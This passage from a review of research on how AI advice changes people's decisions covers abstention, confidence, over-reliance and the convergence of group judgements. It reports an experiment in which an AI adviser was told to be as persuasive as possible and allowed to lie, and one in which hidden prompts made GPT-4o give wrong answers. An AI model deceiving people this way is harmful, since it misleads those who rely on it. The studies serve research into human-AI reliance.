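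The recommendation therefore gives the judge information, which improves decisions, but also moves the threshold, which makes them worse. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that the second effect can outweigh the first, making any recommendation worse than none. This is most likely when the algorithm has much less information than the judge and the extra cost is high. The threshold shift also has a stronger effect in uncertain cases, because a judge who is sure of the right answer doesn't expect to be wrong.

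McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons why a mistake may carry an extra penalty when it goes against advice. The first is institutional, since a doctor who harms a patient after departing from accepted practice is more exposed to a malpractice claim than one who followed it. The second is psychological. People tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, and they may measure their losses against what would have happened if they had taken the advice. As a remedy, McLaughlin and Spiess propose an algorithm that can give a neutral "don't know" when it is unsure. If the neutral response carries no extra penalty, a well-designed algorithm of this kind can always make the human and the algorithm together perform at least as well as the better of the two alone.

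In their example the advice makes the judge more cautious, but the same mechanism can also make a judge less cautious. The clinician with an 80% threshold loses 4 points for a wrong answer. If sharing the blame with the AI halves that loss, she needs only 67% confidence to give the AI's answer. At 75% confidence she should still hedge, but she will now give the AI's answer. If she instead loses 9 points for being wrong after disagreeing with the AI, she will need 90% confidence to give any other answer, so she now has one threshold for agreeing with the AI and a higher one for disagreeing.

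Researchers have suggested several other reasons why someone might drop a cautious answer when the evidence does not justify doing so. Each would reduce the number of cautious answers, so counting them cannot show which reason applies.

| Explanation | What the advice does | What would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower answering threshold | Makes her willing to commit with less confidence | She gives answers at levels of confidence where she used to decline |
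| Anchoring | Pulls her towards the first answer she sees | The order of the advice and her own first judgement matters, and even a suggestion she knows to be random has some pull |
| Fluency read as knowledge | Raises her confidence through polished wording | The same answer from an equally accurate source persuades her more when it is better written |
| Saved effort | Gives her a reason to stop looking for evidence | She checks less, and her hedges return when checking becomes easier |
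| Cost of being wrong against advice | Changes the blame for different mistakes | Her answers change when the rules about blame change but the advice does not |

Several of these could happen at once. A clinician who sees the AI's answer first may stop reading the chart and may also find the answer convincing because it is well written. An experiment that varies only whether people have access to an AI would measure all these effects together.

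### Which explanations researchers have tested

The best direct evidence is on the downside of going against a recommendation, and most of it comes from courts. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied a June 2011 policy change in Kentucky. Judges there could already see an algorithm's prediction of whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. The new policy added a recommendation not to demand money bail from defendants with low or moderate risk. The risk calculation stayed the same, so the recommendation gave judges no new information about the defendant.

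Lenient decisions, meaning those without money bail, rose by about 50% among low-risk and moderate-risk defendants compared with high-risk defendants, whose cases received no such recommendation. Part of this increase could have come from judges who had ignored the predictions before the policy required them to consider the risk level. Albright estimated that judges already used the risk levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% among defendants just below the cut-off for high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points among people with only minor charges and no recorded risk factors, whose low risk was obvious without an algorithm.

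Demanding bail can protect a judge from criticism, much as an unnecessary scan can protect a doctor, so many of these judges may have been giving up defensive caution. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation shifted some of the blame for a bad outcome onto whoever had designed it. The study does not prove this, because the judges may simply have complied with the recommendation as a statement of official policy. It does show that a recommendation can change decisions without adding information, which the simple picture of advice as evidence leaves out.

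*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* compares judges at times of greater and lesser public scrutiny. Judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before a competitive partisan election, and returned to normal shortly afterwards. The number of defendants who missed court or reoffended changed little. This fits the idea that blame affects judges' decisions. But an election also makes it riskier for a judge to release any dangerous defendant, with or without an algorithm, so the result does not isolate the risk of disagreeing with the recommendation.

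For anchoring, researchers have directly tested the effect of order. McLaughlin and Spiess cite experiments by Green and Chen (2019) and by Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in which people followed an algorithm more closely when they saw its advice at the start than when they first gave a provisional judgement. Someone who weighed all the evidence correctly would reach the same answer in either order. The effect of order is well supported, but its cause is less certain. Besides anchoring them, seeing the advice first may discourage people from working out their own answer, and writing down a judgement first may make them reluctant to change it.

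Whether people answer before or after seeing advice may also help explain why studies disagree about how much weight they give it. The participants who judged faces for Kovach and colleagues had to state their own belief before seeing the AI's recommendation, and they changed it only a little afterwards. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research in which people typically moved about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion. Participants in their own study could see the AI's answer before giving one, and they followed it much more readily. The tasks also differ in other ways, particularly because many people can form some impression of a stranger's age without advice but don't know the colour of a cartoon turtle.

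Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that having an answer available lowers the level of confidence at which people are willing to answer, but their data can't distinguish this from a rise in confidence. When no money was at stake, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without AI advice and 75.9 with it. People who became that much more confident would have answered more questions even if their threshold for answering had stayed the same. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by using Koriat and Goldsmith's method to test whether people with AI advice answer at lower levels of confidence.

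These experiments did not test the effect of fluent wording, since every participant with AI advice saw the same style of answer. Marcoccia and colleagues cite related research by Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015), who found that searching the internet led people to overrate how well they could explain things. This suggests that people sometimes mistake access to knowledge for knowledge of their own. It does not show that polished wording causes the mistake, because a search also gives people real information and a sense of having worked for it.

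Researchers have tested only indirectly whether people accept AI answers to save effort. If that were the main reason, paying people for accuracy should bring back many of their cautious answers. When Marcoccia and colleagues offered small payments for correct answers and deducted money for mistakes, people with AI advice remained far less likely to abstain than people without it. Shaw and Nave (2026), whose experiments Marcoccia and colleagues describe, secretly varied whether an AI was right and found that neither payments nor time pressure stopped people from following its mistakes. Saving effort is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect. But a payment of ten cents may not make people try much harder, and neither team recorded whether participants who rejected the AI's answer had checked it elsewhere.

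## Does AI advice make people stop saying "I don't know"?

AI advice almost eliminated abstention in the five experiments that measured this most directly, which Marcoccia and colleagues ran in 2026 with 3,132 participants in total. When no money was at stake, people without AI advice abstained on between 17% and 44% of questions, depending on the experiment, while people with it abstained on between 1% and 6%. It is less clear whether the people with AI advice were wrong to abstain so rarely, because they had little way of knowing how bad the advice was.

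### Six questions about films

Every participant got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the pet that Asenath keeps in *Joseph: King of Dreams*. They typed their own answers and could decline to answer any question. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would probably make something up. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, did so nearly every time. For example, it said on different occasions that Asenath's pet was a monkey, a falcon and a dove, but the pet is a cat.

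In Study 1a, 314 people answered the questions. Some could send each question to the live model, and the others had no AI. The model failed to reply to about a tenth of requests, so in Study 1b the researchers gave 310 new participants recorded answers, picked at random from three that the model had produced earlier for each question.

Study 2 introduced payments for half of its 812 participants, who gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for abstaining. All participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after each question. Study 3, with 843 participants, dropped the confidence ratings and reminded people of the payments at every question. Study 4, with 853, was the same as Study 3 except that the AI's answer appeared automatically, much as AI summaries now appear above search results.

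| Study | Payments | Abstention without AI | Abstention with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI on request | No | 36% | 6% | Not reported | Not reported |
| 1b: recorded AI on request | No | 44% | 3% | Not reported | Not reported |
| 2: confidence ratings added | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2: confidence ratings added | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
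| 3: payment reminders | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3: payment reminders | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4: AI shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4: AI shown automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The percentages are shares of all six questions. Abstention fell sharply in every comparison. The drop was about as large when the advice appeared automatically as when people had to request it, so the effect does not depend on people choosing to consult an AI.

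Press coverage has sometimes combined figures from different experiments. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that abstention fell from 44% to 3% while confidence rose from 30% to 76%. The drop in abstention comes from Study 1b, which had no confidence ratings. In Study 2, which measured confidence, abstention fell from 17% to 1%.

### What payments changed

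In Studies 1a and 1b, a wrong answer left participants no worse off than saying "I don't know", so they had little reason to hold back. In the later studies, participants gained as much for a right answer as they lost for a wrong one, so answering was worthwhile only if they were more than 50% likely to be right.

Before collecting the data, Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that payments would increase abstention, but by less among people with AI advice. The results did not support this, as the effect of payments never differed by a statistically significant amount between people with and without AI advice. In Study 3, payments raised abstention by 9 percentage points without AI and by 6 points with it. In Study 4, they raised it by 5 points without AI, which could be due to chance, and by 6 points with it. In Study 2, payments had no clear effect in either group.

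The researchers conclude that AI advice and payments acted largely independently, but their results don't support so strong a conclusion. In Study 3, the best estimate is that AI advice weakened the effect of payments on abstention by 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the reported standard error, runs from a weakening of 11 points to a strengthening of 5, and a weakening of 9 would have cancelled the effect completely. In proportional terms, payments worked better when people had AI advice, which is the opposite of the prediction. They more than quadrupled abstention among people with AI advice, from 1.7% to 7.8%, but raised it by less than a third among people without AI advice.

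Payments also made people use the advice less. When money was at stake, they requested it on an average of 4.9 of the six questions in Study 2, compared with 5.4 when it was not, and on 4.5 compared with 5.3 in Study 3. People with AI also gave more correct answers when paid for accuracy. In Study 4 they always saw the AI's answer, so they must have improved by rejecting it more often. In Studies 3 and 4, payments reduced wrong answers among people with AI by 12 to 13 percentage points. Roughly half of those were replaced by correct answers and the rest by abstentions. Some people could evidently have done better without payment but had not made the effort, or had not thought it necessary.

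### What the averages imply

Marcoccia and colleagues report how often, on average, people abstained and how often they were correct. The table below gives selective accuracy and what the average participant would earn over six questions under the payment rule, both calculated from the unrounded averages.

| Study | Payments | Selective accuracy without AI | Selective accuracy with AI | Earnings without AI | Earnings with AI |
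|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 33% | 10% | | |
| 2 | Yes | 42% | 18% | -$0.07 | -$0.38 |
| 3 | No | 41% | 11% | | |
| 3 | Yes | 45% | 17% | -$0.03 | -$0.36 |
| 4 | No | 41% | 7% | | |
| 4 | Yes | 45% | 15% | -$0.04 | -$0.39 |

In Study 3, unpaid participants without AI left an average of 1.9 of the six questions unanswered, got 1.7 right and got 2.4 wrong. With AI, the averages were 0.1 unanswered, 0.6 right and 5.3 wrong. Of the roughly 2.8 additional mistakes per person, 1.8 correspond to lost abstentions and 1.0 to lost correct answers. AI advice therefore replaced correct answers as well as abstentions. For example, a person who would have known or guessed that Asenath had a cat wrote down a falcon instead.

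Without payments, people with AI scored between 7% and 11%, about what they would have scored by copying every one of the AI's answers. Of the 18 recorded answers, one (a green turtle) was acceptable and another (a white uniform with blue trim) was partly right, so copying them all would have scored between 6% and 11%.

When money was at stake in Study 3, having AI advice cost the average participant about 33 cents. About 20 cents of this came from abstaining less often and about 13 from giving fewer correct answers. Each lost correct answer cost 20 cents, because the participant missed a gain and also paid a penalty, while each lost abstention cost 10. The total loss is small, but it is most of the £0.30 that participants received for taking part.

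Participants answered too readily even without AI. The average in every group was below zero, which a participant could have earned by declining all six questions. Without AI, selective accuracy in the paid groups was between 42% and 45%, a little below the 50% that would have made answering worthwhile.

### Could participants have known better?

Following the AI was nearly always a mistake, but it may have looked sensible at the time. Participants never saw the model's name and received no feedback on their answers.

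The leading AI assistants of the time would have given participants much better advice. The researchers asked three of these assistants the same questions and published the replies. By their own answer key, ChatGPT-5.5 gave an acceptable answer to five of the six questions, missing only the one about the vehicle that Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Copying its replies would have gained a participant 40 cents under the payment rule. Copying any AI with an accuracy above about 47% would have earned more than the average for people without AI in Study 3. Participants used to assistants of that quality had good reason to expect help with a question about a film.

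The experiments show that AI advice makes people less likely to say "I don't know", even when the advice is wrong. But they cannot show that people disregard how reliable an AI is, because the AI's reliability never varied and participants had little chance to learn it. The researchers acknowledge that they do not know whether abstention would fall as far if the advice were usually right.

A later set of experiments gave people that chance. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), psychology students answered thirty two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. On the first four, the adviser argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. For the last, the researchers chose a question the student had been particularly unsure about.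 The adviser always disagreed with the student on this question, and the researchers measured how often it changed the student's mind.

| Adviser's record on the first four questions | Persuaded on the last question, with feedback | Persuaded on the last question, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Students who learned the correct answer after each conversation became more sceptical of a bad adviser, though the adviser still persuaded most of them. Students who got no feedback did not become more sceptical, even after four wrong answers in a row. They rated the always-wrong adviser as mistaken more often than the always-right one, but still followed it. Students in this experiment began with high trust and lost it only when they saw evidence of errors. If the participants in the film experiments were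 similar, they would have had little reason to start abstaining halfway through.

The comparison warrants caution for two reasons. Jones and colleagues instructed their AI to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to lie, so it differed from a model that makes ordinary mistakes. Students also had to choose one of two options and could not abstain.

A further experiment by the same team suggests that knowledge offers some protection. This time the last question was one the student had answered correctly and with great confidence, and the AI argued for the wrong option. A conversation changed the answer 42% of the time, while a one-line hint that stated the wrong answer did so only 17% of the time. The advice in the film experiments was closer to the hint, since it was only a sentence or two with no chance to argue. It may have had such a strong effect because people knew too little about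 the films to question it.

### What counted as "I don't know"

Some of the fall in "I don't know" responses could reflect people switching to tentative guesses, because the coders counted "green?" as an answer. This is unlikely to be the main explanation, since people with AI advice in Study 2 were highly confident. But the researchers did not count question marks, words such as "maybe" or answers that named two possibilities, so it is unclear whether these kinds of hedging also fell.

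Some participants may have abstained to save time rather than out of caution. Leaving a box empty counted as abstention, and AI advice gave people who wanted to finish quickly an answer they could easily type instead. Part of the fall in abstention could therefore have happened because AI made answering easier, not because people required less certainty. This is less of a concern in the groups that stood to lose money, where abstention was often the better choice. AI advice reduced abstention by at least 19 percentage points in those groups too.

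Asking people to rate their confidence also seems to have reduced abstention. Among unpaid participants without AI, the abstention rate was 17% in Study 2, where everyone rated their confidence, and between 32% and 44% in the other four studies. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that the ratings encouraged people to guess. These were separate experiments, so other differences could have contributed, but Studies 2 and 3 treated unpaid participants almost identically apart from the ratings. Such an effect would make it harder to use confidence ratings to study why abstention falls.

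The experiments also used the same six questions each time, all of one type. With thousands of participants, the averages are precise for those questions, but they do not show what would happen with others. Marcoccia and colleagues expect the same effect wherever an AI readily supplies a confident answer. That is plausible, but people may behave differently when they know the subject well or when a mistake could hurt someone. Apart from technical failures in Study 1a, the AI also never declined to answer, whereas the adviser in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) sometimes replied that it had no advice to give.

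Study 1b replicated the basic result with new participants, and the result appeared again in the later studies, but the same team ran all five studies. No other team appears to have published a direct replication or a reply.

### When the AI is right half the time

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) varied the AI's accuracy in three experiments with 1,372 participants. They used seven puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants with AI access could open a chat with GPT-4o beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

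In the main experiment, people without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with AI access solved 71.0% when the AI was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They opened the chat on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they gave the AI's answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of working out their own.

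The 80% figure overstates how many mistakes the AI caused, because many people give the same wrong answers without help. A wrong AI reduced accuracy by 14 percentage points across all puzzles, including those where people never opened the chat. If it affected only people who opened the chat, it prevented a correct answer on about 27% of the puzzles on which they consulted it, or roughly a third of the cases in which they followed a wrong answer. In the other cases, they would probably have got the puzzle wrong anyway.

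These participants also did slightly better with AI than without it. When the AI was right on half of the puzzles, they averaged about 51% accuracy, around 5 points higher than people working alone, even though they followed many of the AI's errors. In the film experiments, the same readiness to accept advice badly hurt performance because the AI was hardly ever right.

Shaw and Nave then tried to change how people responded to the AI. A limit of 30 seconds per puzzle reduced accuracy with and without AI, and people who used the chat at least twice solved only 12% of the puzzles on which the AI was wrong. In the last experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned at once whether they had been right. They rejected wrong AI answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for participants without payments or feedback. They also followed correct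 advice slightly more often, so they had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

That experiment combined payments with feedback, so it cannot show which mattered more. Marcoccia and colleagues offered payments without feedback and found modest improvements. Jones and colleagues gave feedback without payments, and an adviser with a bad record became much less persuasive. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but feedback looks at least as important as money. This makes sense because payments give people a reason to reject bad advice but do not help them recognise it.

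Shaw and Nave scored each answer only as right or wrong and did not measure abstention. Their results show how readily people accept an AI's mistakes, but not whether those people would otherwise have said "I don't know". An experiment that varied the AI's accuracy, gave feedback and let people decline to answer would test this.

### Confidence that outruns accuracy

Before receiving any advice, the film participants had a fairly realistic idea of how little they knew. In Study 2, unpaid people without AI reported an average confidence of 29.6 and got 28% of the questions right, while those with AI reported 75.9 and got 10% right. The paper's summary describes confidence as nearly doubling, but it was about 2.6 times as high with AI.

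Low ratings from people who had said "I don't know" without AI might explain part of the increase, but only a very small part. Even if all of those ratings had been zero, the average for the remaining answers would have been only about 36.

The confidence ratings also help explain why payments did so little to restore abstention. With money at stake, people with AI reported an average confidence of 73.5, well above the 50% threshold. Most of them could therefore have applied the right threshold but badly overestimated their chance of being right. People without AI reported an average of 37.7 and still answered 79% of the questions, more than those ratings seem to justify.

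Shaw and Nave found a smaller rise in confidence, from 65.3 to 77.0 in the main experiment. They emphasise that confidence rose even though about half of the AI's answers were wrong. But accuracy also rose by about 5 points, so some of the extra confidence was justified. On average, people without AI overrated themselves by about 20 points and people with AI by about 26. Confidence did not fall reliably when a participant received more wrong answers. In the experiment that collected a rating for every puzzle, people were about equally confident whether the AI had been right or wrong. They were still more likely to be correct when they felt surer.

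The students in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues became more confident too. On the last question, which the researchers had picked because the student was unsure of it, average confidence rose from 21% before the conversation to 76% after it, while accuracy fell from 51% to 47%. Some increase in confidence was likely even without the conversation, because people who give an unusually low rating once tend to give a higher one the next time, but this probably does not account for a rise of 55 points.

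An AI's tone may be part of the cause. The review *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgement followed the confidence that an AI expressed. The effect persisted after the AI was gone, and feedback only reduced it. However, in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), whose tasks included planning an event, participants became more confident about the task they had just done but not about other tasks. If inflated confidence does last, people who have used an AI may also abstain less when they work alone. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test this, because their participants answered no further questions after losing access to the AI.

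## Does AI advice reduce the number of answers people keep open?

Someone considering two diagnoses may drop one when an AI names the other, or add a third that the AI suggests. There is less evidence on answers that list several options than on abstention, and it does not show that AI advice generally shortens people's lists. There is better evidence that people who receive the same advice give more similar answers. A group can therefore end up considering fewer possibilities even if each member considers as many as before.

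### What people listed after consulting a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of self-diagnosis in which 1,298 people in the UK were asked to imagine falling ill at home. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache on a night out, and four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each scenario. Participants chose what kind of care to seek and named every condition they considered relevant to that choice. A response counted as correct if it included at least one condition on the doctors' list, and wrong entries carried no penalty.

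The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a health website. Each group produced 600 responses.

| Group | Model alone names a relevant condition | Model mentions one in conversation | Relevant conditions per participant response (95% interval) |
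|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42 to 0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39 to 0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34 to 0.43 |
| Control | | | 0.55 to 0.67 |

Given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of success were 1.76 times those of the people using models, which implies a rate of at most about 48%.

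Part of the loss came from what people told the models. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important symptoms. Some participants mainly asked closed questions, such as whether the problem could be stress, which gave the model little room to suggest anything else. Even so, the models mentioned a relevant condition about twice as often as participants wrote one down.

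On average, a model mentioned 2.21 conditions in a conversation, and 34.0% of them were correct. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the model's suggestions would have given about 34%, so participants were only slightly better than chance at telling good suggestions from bad ones. Some may have favoured the model's first suggestion, as people seem to have done on some questions in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), where the correct answer was often the second of two AI suggestions.

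A participant who copied down everything the model mentioned would have scored about 70%, partly because the scoring rewarded long lists and ignored their errors. About two-thirds of the entries on such a list would have been wrong, and the list would have been little help to a patient's doctor.

### Did the lists get shorter?

The fall from 2.21 conditions to 1.33 doesn't show that AI advice narrows people's answers, because it compares those answers with the AI's suggestions rather than with what people would have answered without the AI. Someone who would have named one condition on her own, but names two after the AI suggests three, is keeping more options open.

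The article gives the average list length only for people who used a model, which was 1.33 conditions. The control group's average would help to show whether the models narrowed people's answers, because the other results fit more than one explanation. Control participants named about 0.61 relevant conditions per response, compared with about 0.44 for people using the models, judging by the midpoints of the intervals in the table. If each condition on a list was equally likely to be relevant in every group, the control lists must have been about 40% longer, with nearly 1.9 conditions each, and the models narrowed people's answers. But if the control lists also averaged 1.33 conditions, they did not, and control participants were better at choosing what to write.

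Even a full count would not show how many conditions people would list without help, because search engines and health websites also suggest possible illnesses. The trial compares two sources of advice, and either could lengthen or shorten a list.

The confidence ratings also show little sign that people kept fewer answers open. People using GPT-4o or Llama 3 were about as confident as the control group, and people using Command R+ were less confident. Confidence did not rise sharply as it did in the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, perhaps because the trial's control group could search the web, an option not offered to the film participants without AI.

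The trial also measured how cautious participants were in choosing care. They picked one of five options, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. That choice is separate from how many illnesses they had in mind, since a person can feel sure that she has a migraine and still go to hospital.

Every group tended to underestimate how urgently the patient needed care. People using GPT-4o tended to choose slightly more urgent care than the control group. If we compared one random response from each group, the GPT-4o user's choice would be more urgent 53.6% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% if there were no difference. A gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time, but the researchers made three such comparisons and do not treat the result as significant. The differences for the other two models were smaller. The advice therefore did not clearly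 make people more or less cautious about seeking care.

Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024, and they expect newer models to have better medical knowledge. They are less sure that users will benefit, since much of the useful information was already in the conversations and people failed to pick it out.

### From one person's options to a group's

A group can keep several answers open even when each member commits to only one, as long as they don't all commit to the same one. If three clinicians independently diagnose pneumonia and a fourth diagnoses a clot, the team can consider both. If all four have read the same AI advice, the team may never consider a clot.

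Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?* using a mathematical model, experiments and a simulation. They found that AI advice made individuals more accurate, but it also made their answers more alike and reduced each person's "unique human knowledge", which they define as what humans know that an AI does not. In simulations based on the experimental data, groups with AI advice were far less effective than groups without it.

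A constructed example shows how a group can get worse while its members get better. Suppose people answer 100 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on 80 of them. A person's unique knowledge is the number of questions she gets right among the 20 the AI gets wrong.

| | Without AI advice | With AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| One person: right where the AI is right (80 questions) | 58 | 77 |
| One person: right where the AI is wrong (20 questions) | 12 | 5 |
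| One person: total | 70 | 82 |
| Majority vote of eleven such people: total | 91 | 81 |

With advice, each person gains 19 correct answers where the AI is right and loses 7 where it is wrong, a net gain of 12. Those 7 losses hurt the majority vote. On a question that the AI gets wrong, each person has a 60% chance of being right without advice, and a majority of eleven people is right about 75% of the time. With advice, each person's chance falls to 25%, and the majority is right only about 3% of the time. The group now gets 81 questions right, almost exactly what the AI would get by itself, so the AI has in effect replaced the group even though each member does better than the AI.

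The example assumes that people's mistakes are independent within each type of question. This makes the group without AI look better than it would in practice, because people share misconceptions even when they have never met. The example also assumes that group members vote without talking. In a meeting, the one clinician who still suspects a clot might persuade the others.

How much the loss matters depends on how an organisation uses the answers. If clinicians treat their own patients without discussing cases with each other, only individual accuracy matters, and the advice in the example is an improvement. If a hospital asks for second opinions, they are much less useful when both doctors have consulted the same AI. The loss also matters to an organisation that relies on its staff to notice systematic faults in the AI.

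Studies of individual accuracy can't detect this kind of loss. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), 991 people forecast the answers to six questions, and those with an advanced AI assistant were 24% to 28% more accurate than those with a weaker one. Accuracy improved even when the researchers had designed the assistant to be overconfident and to neglect base rates. Despite individual gains of this size, the group forecast could get better or worse, depending on whether people still made different mistakes.

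### Would using different AIs help?

If people's answers converge because they all consult the same AI, consulting different AIs helps only if those AIs make different mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the errors rise and fall together exactly. The correlation was about the same without the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. For comparison, Spiro cites earlier estimates of 0.1 to 0.3 for the correlation between human forecasters' errors.

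Spiro concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise". The high correlation between their errors comes partly from how the study defines an error, which is the forecast probability minus the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. Two forecasters who knew nothing and independently gave random answers near 50% would have almost perfectly correlated errors, because both would be about 0.5 too low whenever the event happened and about 0.5 too high whenever it didn't. So the correlation doesn't prove that the models share false beliefs, though it does show that averaging the three forecasts would remove little of their error.

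Human forecasters on the site would have lost much accuracy by copying these models. Their combined forecasts had an average squared error of 0.084, while the models' errors ranged from 0.161 to 0.183. The gap is wide, although the comparison is not quite fair because the models saw only the question and a short background text.

Spiro found no clear sign that the forecasters had started to copy AI models. He checked whether the group's forecasts on 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 moved towards those the models would have produced. They did, but they also moved towards the truth, as forecasts normally do when more information arrives. After adjusting for this, every 10 points of distance between the group's forecasts and the models' was associated with a shift of 0.2 points towards the models. The 95% confidence interval runs from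 0.3 points away from the models to 0.7 points towards them.

This is weak evidence against convergence. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. The later forecasts date from about two months after ChatGPT's release, when few forecasters could have relied on it, and the models used for comparison did not exist yet. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and the site combines their forecasts in a way that a few people copying AI answers would hardly affect. The result may therefore not apply to office workers who all ask a chatbot the same question.

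The same AI can also give different people different advice. In the medical trial, two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. This inconsistency is dangerous for a patient who consults the model alone, but in a group it does less harm than a consistent error because some members will get the right answer.

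### When the advice itself is cautious

If an AI's advice is cautious, people who converge on it should become more cautious. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* with 400 South Korean employees aged 35 to 55 whose workplace pensions let them choose their own investments.

Participants first divided a hypothetical pension among eleven products, from a guaranteed deposit to very risky funds. The researchers then showed each participant one of two AI recommendations, chosen at random, and let them revise their choices. The recommendations came from different models given the same product information, and one was much more cautious. Participants received a bonus of between 500 and 30,000 won, depending on how their final portfolio performed in a computer simulation.

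| | Cautious recommendation | Aggressive recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Products held | 10 | 7 |
| Largest single holding | 20% | 30% |
| Share in the two lowest-risk products | 40% | 20% |
| Share in high-risk and very-high-risk products | 20% | 60% |

About 81% of people changed their portfolios after seeing either an aggressive or a cautious recommendation, and 95% of those who did moved in the recommended direction, typically making about half of the suggested change. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations was reflected in the final portfolios. People who saw the aggressive recommendation ended with 13.7 percentage points more in high-risk products than people who saw the cautious one, and their portfolios were more volatile.

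The study had no group that revised its choices without advice, so some of the changes could have come from taking a second look. That can't explain why the two groups ended up so far apart, because people were randomly assigned to a recommendation. The average starting portfolio's risk was also between that of the two recommendations. Among people who revised after seeing the cautious recommendation without an explanation, volatility fell by about 1.5 percentage points, from a typical starting level of around 7.5. The corresponding rise among people who saw the aggressive recommendation was about 0.6 points and could have been due to chance. The clearer effect of AI advice on risk in this study was therefore to make people more careful.

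The advice also changed how widely people spread their money. People who saw the cautious recommendation ended with 0.84 more products than people who saw the aggressive one, which is 28% of the three-product gap between the recommendations. The two groups' largest holdings did not differ detectably in size, so the additional products were probably small positions. It is unclear how much of the 0.84-product difference came from one group adding products and how much from the other dropping them.

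Spreading money across several investments is only partly like giving a multi-option answer. Both avoid committing to one option, but a doctor is trying to find the true cause of a patient's symptoms, whereas an investor has no single correct product to find and might sensibly hold several even if she knew the risks exactly. Caution was not clearly better here either, because the two groups' portfolios did not differ detectably in return relative to risk. The advice changed how much risk people took without making them noticeably better at investing.

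People in this experiment kept much more of their own judgement than people in the film experiments did. Several differences could explain this. The pension savers had to commit to a choice before seeing any advice, could adopt part of a recommendation, and already faced this kind of decision in real life. Many also overrated their own choices. About 27% believed that their original portfolio offered both a higher return and lower risk than the recommendation, but only 3% had such a portfolio. People with this mistaken belief moved about 14% of the way to the recommendation, compared with 26% for everyone else. The researchers asked about the belief after the decision, so some people may have adopted it to justify their choice.

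Choi and colleagues gave everyone in a group the same recommendation, which probably made their choices more uniform than they would be in ordinary use. When the researchers gave each model the same request 100 times, the more cautious model produced its most common portfolio only 16 times, and the other model produced its most common one 32 times.

Across these studies, people's answers seem to move towards the form of the AI's advice (one answer or several) as well as its content. In the film experiments, the AI always offered one answer, and people stopped abstaining. In the study by McDuff and colleagues, the AI offered a list of diagnoses, and clinicians' own lists grew longer. Methods that give people a set of possible answers instead of one are based on the same idea. But the studies differ in so many other ways that the pattern is only suggestive. A direct test would keep the AI's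 accuracy the same and randomly vary how many possibilities it names.

### Less specific answers in professional work

Several professions have a standard way to record a cautious answer. A radiologist can describe a shadow on a scan as indeterminate, a forensic examiner can report that a fingerprint comparison was inconclusive, and a naturalist who can't tell two similar beetles apart can name only the genus, the group of related species to which both belong. Researchers can use these records to count cautious answers in real work, where nobody has designed the questions to mislead people.

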